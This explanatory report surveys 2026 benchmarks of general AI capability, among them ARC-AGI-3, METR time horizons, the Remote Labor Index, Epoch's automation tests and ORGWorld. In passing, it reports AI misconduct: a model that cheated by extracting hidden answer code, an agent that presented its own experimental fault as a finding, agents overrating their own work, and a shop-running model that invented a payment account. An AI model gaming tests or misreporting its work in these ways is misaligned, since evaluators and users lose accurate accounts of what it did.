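It is weaker evidence that a model can choose goals independently, even though the foundation lists goal-setting among the abilities it tests. The model is prompted to win, and the designer has already decided what winning means. A model that correctly infers the designer's goal has shown initiative, but it hasn't chosen the goal itself.

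ARC Prize acknowledges other limits: the games have a narrow format and fixed goals, and they are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player who has found a rule can therefore rely on it. The game also confirms success by opening the next level, and few real jobs give such quick and certain feedback. The foundation had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it did not call Astra AGI.

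Training could also have made the games less unfamiliar than they look. The foundation believes this happened with its earlier puzzles. While solving one of them, a Gemini 3 model correctly used the benchmark's code for colours, which wasn't in the prompt. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation hid most of the games and made them different from the public ones. A developer could still train a model on thousands of invented games in the same format, and a high score alone can't show whether that has happened.

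The ability also does not carry over to everything else. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on these games but failed every time with the simulated washing machine. The foundation is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. Faisal says its tasks will require a system to come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

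## How long a task can a model finish without help?

The strongest models of late 2026 can finish software tasks that take a human expert about a working week, though only about half the time. This length is called a time horizon, a measure that the research non-profit METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Unlike the ARC-AGI-3 games, METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and they test how difficult a job can become before the model can no longer finish it alone.

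### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks. The version it used for much of 2026 had 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Examples in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) include looking up a fact on Google, implementing a function and training a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories). Each task has written instructions and an automatic scorer.

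People are then timed as they attempt the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average, who generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. About four people attempt a typical task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate for those.

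The model attempts each task several times in a harness, without human help. Reviewers check for runs in which it cheated and correct the scores. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

The human time for the task is t, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same S-shaped function that Epoch AI uses for its index, applied here to the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from ten to twenty. A computer searches for the values of h and β that best match the model's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon for any other success rate p follows by rearranging the formula:

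horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For a success rate of 80%, the bracketed term equals a quarter. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 1 therefore has an 80% horizon of one hour. If β were 0.5, the curve would be flatter and the 80% horizon would be 15 minutes.

### A measure of difficulty

A time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, based on how long the task takes people. METR warns that it is not the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. Anthropic's figures for how long Claude Code works in each turn measure running time, so they aren't directly comparable with METR's.

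METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR looked at tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, using a GPT-5 agent whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This weakens the case for running an agent again after it fails, since more attempts don't help with a task that it fails every time.

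The human times are for people who are new to the project, like a recent hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows the software would finish sooner, so an eight-hour horizon corresponds to tasks that would take that employee less than eight hours.

### From four minutes to a working week

The figures for 2023 to 2025 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The November 2026 figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from a larger set of tasks, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

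| Model | Year | 50% horizon | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
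| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week | No figure |

METR originally found that the longest horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. On the 228-task version, growth was faster for newer models, with the horizon doubling about every 131 days for those released since 2023 and about every 89 days for those released since 2024.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its task collection as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of the tasks. The margin for Opus 4.6 is wide because a test with few failures can't show how much harder the tasks would have to be before the model failed half of them. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

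Two evaluations that summer showed how hard it had become to measure what models can do. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's ability. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved, although it sometimes misread subtle instructions. In the same month, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it counted attempts to cheat. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same type of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. If METR counts such a run as a success, it credits the model with work the model didn't do, but if METR counts it as a failure, it may miss that the model could have done the task honestly.

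*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, added much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main results from the news site The Information: GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the longest horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold each year. These two figures fit the earlier measurements. GPT-6 Astra came about seven months after Opus 4.6, which is time for nearly two doublings and would turn 12 hours into about 46.

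Progress has also been faster than people close to the work expected. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

"About a working week" is a rough figure, however, because most of the human times in the new collection are estimates. Few experts will spend a week or more on a test task. When METR compared its earlier estimates with real timings, about 80% were within a factor of four. A task that METR puts at 40 hours might actually take 10 hours or 160. Such errors partly cancel out over many tasks, but a general tendency to guess too high or too low would still skew the overall figure.

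In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how an error shared by all the human task times would affect the results. If those times were all wrong by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would move by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 17 and 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, since an error that stretches every task equally doesn't affect the rate of growth. It could be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, whose times would make those tasks look shorter than they are, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

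### Reliability at 80% and 99%

An even chance of success isn't enough for most work that nobody will check. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple way to estimate how the horizon shrinks when the required reliability rises. In his half-life model, a fatal mistake is equally likely in every hour of the task, measured in human time, so the chance of success falls like the number of atoms left in a radioactive sample:

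chance of success = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has about a 1.7% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour. It would have an 80% chance of finishing a task of about 13 hours, and a 99% chance of finishing one of about 35 minutes. An employer who could accept at most one failure in a hundred could therefore use the model only for tasks of about half an hour, despite its 40-hour horizon.

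METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than the half-life model predicts. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original results for GPT-5. METR's analysis implies an 80% horizon of a little over an hour for Opus 4.6.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, half-life model | 80% horizon, METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 3 hours 52 minutes | A little over 1 hour |

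If GPT-6 Astra's results followed the pattern of either of these models, a 40-hour horizon would shrink to between four and seven hours at an 80% success rate.

One likely reason for the difference is that tasks of the same length vary in how hard they are for an AI model. Ord's basic model assumes that failure is random and can happen at any point in a task, but GPT-5 always failed some two-hour tasks and never failed others. Some 20-minute tasks are probably also impossible for an AI model, and some 20-hour tasks easy. This variation flattens the curve of success rate against task length, so success falls below 80% on fairly short tasks but doesn't fall to 50% until tasks are much longer.

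Part of the difference comes from the logistic curve that METR fits to the results. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the fitted curve becomes flatter everywhere. METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results to show success on every task under 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, while its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. For a 50% horizon of 9 hours, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of just under three hours, which is much closer to the horizon from METR's curve.

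METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. Extending the fitted curve gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of about half a minute, while the half-life model gives two minutes, but neither estimate is very reliable. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so METR expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. Even if they do, a 99% horizon of 35 minutes would need almost four doublings to reach a full working day, which would take a little over a year at the current pace.

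### How much depends on METR's choices

The choice of tasks affects the estimates most. METR says its margins of error, often a factor of two in each direction, come mostly from having too few tasks to cover such a wide range of lengths. When it moved from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Only 31 of the 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on five of those.

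A few tasks can change a leading model's result. When METR removed the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks that involve improving a program's performance. A model could do well on public tasks if it had seen the answers in training, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks, and Opus 4.6 was good at similar tasks elsewhere.

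The choice of curve matters less, though it isn't trivial. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its calculations that had raised recent models' 50% horizons by up to a quarter. It then tried other reasonable curves, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Most of METR's checks suggest that the published 50% figures were somewhat too high. But ErnestScribbler found that METR makes hard tasks look shorter than they are by ignoring the time people spend on failed attempts. Accounting for those attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

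Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that tasks get steadily harder for models with the logarithm of the time they take humans. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of 26 models and compared it with the human time. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted the results of held-out tasks better than METR's.

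This is a stronger form of Lewis's objection to Epoch's index, because it locates the unequal steps on the scale. It mostly affects older models. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about an hour, so much of the apparent progress between them fell in the flat region. The leading models of 2026 are well beyond it. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their method doesn't use release dates. They recommend repeating the check whenever METR adds longer tasks, because the relationship may not stay regular at 40 or 100 hours.

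### Software tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks are a narrow sample of the work people do, and they leave out jobs such as negotiating contracts and calming down customers. METR accepts this, and in follow-up work it found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different time horizons. It expects horizons across all paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude. If they varied by a factor of 1,000, a model that could manage a 40-hour programming task would be limited to tasks of about two and a half minutes in its weakest field. A time horizon is therefore weak evidence of generality, because it measures how long a task models can finish in the fields where they are strongest.

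The tasks are also cleaner than real work. Each has complete instructions and a definite end, and software can check the result. METR designed them this way to be fair to both people and models, but an employee often has to find out what a client wants or notice that the instructions are wrong. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks. They also did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it.

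The most severe criticism uses data from inside the AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with what OpenAI and Google have published about the work their own staff give to models. According to Faisal's summary, Naam puts the adjusted 80% horizon on this work at about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. He argues that METR's trend implies horizons of about six and nine hours, which are 41 and 33 times longer.

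Naam extrapolated those longer horizons from scores on Epoch's index, and METR did not measure them, so they are more uncertain. Naam also lists an objection from the responses to his article, that the companies' staff may assign tasks nobody could do. But even if the extrapolated figures were five times too high, they would still be more than six times the companies' figures. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's evidence is a good reason not to convert a time horizon directly into hours of office work, and tests on complete projects support the same conclusion. However, Naam's evidence doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly.

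### Tests of judgment

For the November update, METR added tasks that depend on judgment and that software can't grade. METR is mainly interested in AI research, where somebody has to decide which question is worth months of work. How far models can take over such decisions affects how quickly AI could speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines that speedup.

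In one of the new tasks, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, but METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, models had been "clearly below the bar".

News reports have confused these two results. A summary of Faisal's article states that "no model cleared the bar", which conflicts with the rating the article quotes for Opus 5.5. The results are compatible if METR's bar was lower than its standard for a test it would run. A job applicant's research proposal can likewise earn an interview even if nobody wants to carry it out. Opus 5.5 had roughly met the minimum standard but had not yet produced anything that saved METR's researchers work.

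In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) included a collection of rated conceptual arguments in its September tests of Opus 5.5, and the new task appears to be of the same kind. Philosophical arguments have no agreed correct grades, so a test like this has to use human ratings as the standard. A model that disagreed with the raters for good reasons would lose marks, so this result is weaker evidence of poor judgment than the models' failure to design a useful evaluation.

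METR had seen similar weaknesses in June, when Claude Mythos 5 made poor choices on an open-ended research task about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. By September, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar division in benchmark scores, with progress speeding up mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

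The evidence on judgment is thin because METR has only a few tasks that test it. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The change in METR's ratings over a year is a real improvement, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from ratings like "clearly below" and "borderline above", because they aren't quantities.

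## Can models do whole jobs, or only separate tasks?

The best models of late 2026 can do many of the separate tasks in a job, but a client or employer would still reject most of their attempts at complete pieces of professional work. On real freelance projects, the highest published success rate is about 16%. In simulated companies, the best model completes about 70% of workdays correctly.

A job leaves more for the worker to decide than METR's tasks do, including what the client wants and when the result is ready to hand over.

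### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests agents on 240 freelance projects, each paired with the work a professional produced for it. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built it with Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the two groups began with 550 projects from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and kept those that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

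An agent receives the client's brief and any files that came with it. Three people then vote on whether a reasonable client would accept its work as meeting the brief at least as well as the freelancer's. The share of projects that pass is the automation rate. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, but agreement would be high even by chance because nearly every project failed at launch. Two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

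The best agent at launch in October 2025 had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the later results.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

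Many reports gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1%. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, that figure covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22 of the 240 projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The revised figure matches 38 successes in 240 (15.8%), so the Center probably finished the remaining projects later. These results don't include newer models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

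The best rate nearly quadrupled within weeks, faster than one of the people running the test expected. In June 2026, when the rate was still 4.2%, Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI predicted that agents would not improve quickly, according to a Chinese-language report, 商傳媒's *AI Agent表現不如預期 新研究揭不到5%任務能獨力完成* (2026).

### How much of the increase came from the harness?

The three newest models in the table also had a better harness than the earlier ones. The Center ran them in Claude Code or Codex on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and gave them up to 24 hours for each project. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would. It opened the files, took screenshots and compared the work with the brief. The first agent then revised the work until the reviewer approved it or the budget ran out.

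The Center introduced the reviewer because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work. It says the reviewer improves results but not by how much, so nobody can tell how much of the rise from 4.2% to 15.8% came from better models. The difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is easier to attribute to the models, since both ran in Claude Code with a reviewer.

However, Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while the other two models had $50 and agents at launch had $30. Fable 5 costs more for each piece of text it processes, and the Center set the limits so that few projects would reach them. A $50 limit would have cut off more of Fable 5's work. The larger budget therefore seems fair for measuring ability, but the automation rate is a poor measure of value for money. If every attempt had used its full budget, each acceptable project would have cost about $950 with Fable 5 and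 $600 with Opus 4.8. The true costs were lower, but a client would also have to pay somebody to find the one acceptable project in about every six that Fable 5 produced.

### Why AI graders overrated the work

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center tried using an AI grader. The grader opened the agent's work and the freelancer's in real applications, then decided whether a client would accept the agent's version. The Center adjusted the grader's pass mark until the results for four earlier models matched the human evaluators' combined rate of 3.3%, then applied the grader to two newer models.

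| Model | Human evaluators | AI grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI grader still put the models in roughly the right order, but it made them look two to three times as successful as they were.

Grading one of these projects takes many of the skills needed to do it. For example, one client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was meant to show was crude and misshapen. A grader could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right program and inspecting it, and AI agents are still bad at using such programs.

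The reviewing agent may have made the problem worse. If a model revises its work until an AI reviewer approves it, the remaining faults are likely to be ones that an AI grader would also miss.

### Long projects are not always harder

METR's time horizons depend on models doing worse at tasks that take people longer. The Center did not find this pattern in the RLI, where success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as tasks took people longer.

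Current models can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can sometimes do quickly, but they can finish some coding or digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. A client therefore can't use a model's time horizon in programming to judge whether it could make a one-minute animation, and the Center decided not to calculate a horizon for the RLI.

### Tasks from a research group

Epoch AI tests models on work that its own staff do. Its *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes the original experiment, in which a researcher gave the best agents available tasks from his own job. The agents failed every task. Epoch AI has since expanded the idea into the Epoch Automation Reports. For the October 2026 version, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

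Each task has a rubric that lists what Epoch would expect of an employee's work. A score of 100% means that Epoch would be happy to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that if an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or asked for revisions.

In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models in a pilot experiment, a small trial that researchers run before a full study. It set too low a limit on how much text the models could produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

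The mistake is like taking away pupils' exam papers after ten minutes and concluding that they don't know the answers. Astra's experiment might still have met many of the requirements, such as running the right models and writing up the results. But its conclusion would have misled anyone who relied on it, so the work could be worse than useless unless somebody checked it.

When Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic, the model had many examples of the group's style, but it crammed so much information into the chart that the message was hard to see. An Epoch designer given the same assignment produced a simple, clear version. Models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required them to use judgment or infer a pattern from examples.

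Epoch had dropped one task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt. The group now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that models can already do keeps the test useful but lowers the average score, so the 65% understates how much of Epoch's work models can do.

In November, Epoch tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and Hong reports that none met its standard for an employee. The tasks all come from one small research group, so the results are weak evidence of how models would do in a hospital or a law firm. The advantage of using these tasks is that the people setting the standard know exactly what they need from the work.

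### Work from 55 fields

Agents' Last Exam covers a much wider range of occupations. It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, which its designers chose using the US government's classification of occupations, leaving out sectors where the main work isn't done on a computer. More than 250 experts helped create the test and submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, give the example of putting a running cheetah into footage of a different race, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out of the original video and matching the colours. Applying a colour filter would be too small a task.

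The agent works on a remote computer with the necessary software and saves its results in a folder. A program then checks them against an expert's version or a detailed rubric. This avoids the cost of human evaluators, but it excludes work that a program can't check. The test can't include a task like "Design an RPG game with monsters", which has no correct answer, but it can ask an agent to rebuild an existing game, because a program can compare the maps, characters and events with the original. The test can therefore show whether an agent can carry out a professional's design, but it shows much less about whether the agent could come up with a good one.

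The best agent in the June 2026 results was GPT-5.5 in Codex. It passed 82% of Terminal-Bench, the test of technical computer work, but less than half of the easiest group of tasks in Agents' Last Exam and under 10% of the hardest. The leading combinations of model and harness averaged below 1% on the hardest group. These scores predate GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2, so they are a poor guide to what the best agents can do now.

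Kan and colleagues, who made the GDPx test, object to choosing fields from a list of occupations. They argue that AI's effects will be concentrated in a few areas and that testers should focus on those. That makes sense for predicting where companies will spend money on AI. But a test of whether a model is general needs to include ordinary fields too, because testing only the most valuable ones would miss many of the model's weaknesses.

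### A simulated day at the office

*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tests whether an agent can manage several responsibilities at once. It simulates 56 companies, each with a nine-hour workday. The agent uses nine business systems and has 15 simulated colleagues. Each company also has a handbook of 29 documents, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026).

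During the day, the agent handles routine requests while working on a project that involves several departments. Only colleagues can do some parts of the project, so the agent has to ask for them in time and track what is still missing. New events can change what is most urgent. An agent that spent the whole morning on the project might miss a request with a noon deadline.

A program checks the results at the end. The agent passes only if it has completed every required duty and done nothing the rules prohibit. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 39 of the 56 workdays (69.6%), and Gemini 4 Carbon passed 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models passed fewer than 20%.

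Fable 5.2's score is impressive under such a strict rule. An employee who forgot one minor request could usually deal with it the next morning. But a company couldn't leave the model unsupervised if it made a mistake on three days out of ten and nobody knew which days.

The simulated colleagues may also be easier to work with than real ones. *CoworkerBench* (2026), which presents a similar test, notes that ORGWorld's colleagues follow scripts. Real colleagues misunderstand requests, change their minds and promise things they don't deliver. A script could include some of this behaviour, but only if its author thought of it.

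### Running a business

Businesses depend on decisions whose effects build up over weeks, and a test limited to a single project or workday can't capture those effects. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while people did the physical work.

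The model was good at finding suppliers for unusual products, but it sold metal cubes for less than they cost. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Staff also persuaded it to give them discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for one, the model announced that it would end the discounts, then started offering them again within days. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model for the job.

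This trial is poor evidence of how a 2026 model would do, because it involved one shop, a model much weaker than today's, and customers who enjoyed testing what it would let them do. But it did show that the model could recognise a mistake and still repeat it the following week, a weakness that shorter tests can miss. A shopkeeper is expected to learn from losses, which a model with fixed weights can do only by relying on its notes.

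### Why the scores vary so much

The four tests all involve realistic work, but their headline scores measure different things.

| Test | What the agent must do | Who or what grades it | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Match a freelancer's finished project | People | 15.8% of projects (Fable 5) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Meet the standard for an Epoch employee | A rubric for each task | 65% of requirements on average (Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) |
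| Agents' Last Exam | Reproduce an expert's result | Software | Under 10% of the hardest tasks (GPT-5.5) |
| ORGWorld | Complete every duty in a workday and break no rules | Software | 69.6% of workdays (Fable 5.2) |

Partial credit makes a large difference to scores. An agent that met 13 of the 20 requirements on every task would score 65% under Epoch's method and zero under ORGWorld's. By ORGWorld's stricter standard, its 69.6% is a much greater achievement than Epoch's 65%. With partial credit, Fable 5.2's ORGWorld score would be even higher, because the model presumably did some of its duties correctly on the days it failed.

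The choice of grader also affects what the tests can include. *ShellBench* (2026), which introduces a test of everyday personal tasks, compares several others based on professional work. In GDPval, experts choose between the model's work and a professional's without knowing which is which. APEX-Agents uses an AI grader with a rubric for banking, consulting and legal work, and also reports how often an agent succeeds in all eight attempts. AutomationBench uses fixed checks on the final state of simulated business software. These checks are consistent and cost little to run, but they can't measure qualities such as whether a logo looks amateurish.

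An agent's result also depends on how much it knows about the assignment. In ORGWorld, a handbook explains the company's procedures and the agent can contact colleagues. An RLI agent has only the brief and its files. Scale Labs excluded projects that required direct contact with clients, but a freelancer with an ambiguous brief can often still ask a question. When an agent fails, the automation rate doesn't show whether it lacked skill or information.

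Tools matter most for visual work. An agent that can write code but can't see the screen may be unable to use design software, so Agents' Last Exam is intended for agents that can do both. The Center gave its agents mostly free programs, such as Blender for 3D models and GIMP for images. These are capable, but a model might do better with different software or a library of ready-made designs.

The tests also used models of different ages. GPT-5.5's results on Agents' Last Exam date from June and Fable 5.2's results on ORGWorld from December, so some of the gap between them must be due to progress. A fair comparison would run the same model, in the same harness, on all four tests.

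Even if the tests were otherwise the same, jaggedness would probably produce different scores because the kinds of work differ. ORGWorld mainly involves following written procedures and keeping track of commitments, and a good result can be defined in advance. Many RLI projects depend on visual quality, and Epoch's tasks often depend on judgment.

### Failures that recur

Several weaknesses appear in more than one test. Agents often deliver work with parts missing. At the RLI's launch, 35.7% of failed projects were incomplete, with problems such as missing files and videos that stopped too early. In 14.8%, the parts didn't match, as when a house changed its design between two views. In June 2026, Sehwag said that agents could do some parts of a project but struggled to understand the brief, finish every part and combine them into a coherent whole.

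Some omissions are harder to notice because the client never asked for the missing information. Surge AI, which supplies data to AI developers, tested agents on tax work in *DAYJOB* (2026). In one example, Anna asked whether to sell her home in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would meet the residence condition for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, but it didn't mention that she would stop meeting the condition around the end of August 2027. If the sale was delayed past then, she could lose the tax break.

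Agents are also poor judges of their own work. GPT-6 Astra treated a fault in its experiment as a discovery, and the RLI agents needed a separate reviewer because they accepted their own work too readily. This limits independence more than a lack of skill would, because an agent that detects it can't do a task can ask for help, while one that mistakes bad work for good will hand it over without warning.

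Poor quality was the most common problem in the early RLI results, affecting 45.6% of the failed projects. Newer models have improved, but their work still has flaws in the details. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone. Fable 5's design was far better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. None of the three Fable 5 projects the Center chose as examples would have been acceptable to a client.

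It is hard to tell which of these weaknesses will last. The detailed breakdown of RLI failures covers 2025 models, which also often submitted empty or corrupt files. Better harnesses can catch these basic errors. They are less likely to catch a tax deadline left out of an answer, because a reviewer that compares the answer with the client's question would find nothing wrong.

### From tasks to jobs

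Tests of separate tasks show steadier progress. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers on over 6,000 tasks that involve text. They found that models were mostly improving gradually across many kinds of work, with little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few tasks.

That is compatible with the rapid rise on the RLI. A client may reject a whole project because of one bad part, so small improvements in each part can go unnoticed for a long time. Once the weakest parts become acceptable, many projects may start to pass at about the same time. The same could happen in Epoch's tests. An average score of 65% doesn't mean models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because the remaining requirements may be much harder than the ones they already meet.

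Employers can hand over some tasks before a model can do a whole job. Epoch has already handed over part of its chart-making while keeping the people who decide which charts to make. Hong and colleagues expect more tasks to follow as models reach the standard for each one. Until a model reaches that standard, a person has to check and correct its work, which can take up much of the time the model saves.

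## Do the claims that AGI has arrived hold up?

AGI has arrived if the term means a system that can attempt almost any intellectual task people can put into words, but not if it means one that matches people at all of those tasks or that employers could leave to do most jobs alone. Many people in this debate agree on what current models can do. They disagree about how good a system must be to count as AGI, or whether it must act on its own. Only a few of their disputes are about facts that a test could settle.

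### The argument from breadth

The argument that AGI has arrived dates from 2023, when Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* listed five ways chatbots such as ChatGPT were already general. The models could discuss any topic that people had written about online and do many kinds of task. They worked in dozens of languages, and some handled images and sound as well as text. They could also follow instructions for tasks nobody had trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig considered this especially important because it meant a model could do things its designers never imagined.

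Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared these models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Today's computers are far faster and more reliable, but ENIAC was already general. They accepted that the chatbots invented court cases and got simple sums wrong, but argued that fixing every flaw would mean building a superintelligence. That goes too far, since many ordinary people can do simple sums and don't invent court cases.

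They didn't settle whether the models had agency. A screwdriver has a purpose, but any agency belongs to the person who made it or uses it. They thought it was harder to say this of a model that can write its own prompts. They also discussed a test proposed by Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, in which a system must turn $100,000 into a million dollars online. They expected that models would soon be able to do all of this reliably.

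Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, compared the claim that AGI had arrived to earlier overconfidence, such as Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that a summer was enough time to solve computer vision. Past mistakes are a reason for caution, but they don't show what the 2023 models lacked. Morris and colleagues object that a task should count towards a model's breadth only if the model does it reliably. Their objection is more useful because testers can check whether a model meets that standard.

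### The *Nature* comment and the oracle

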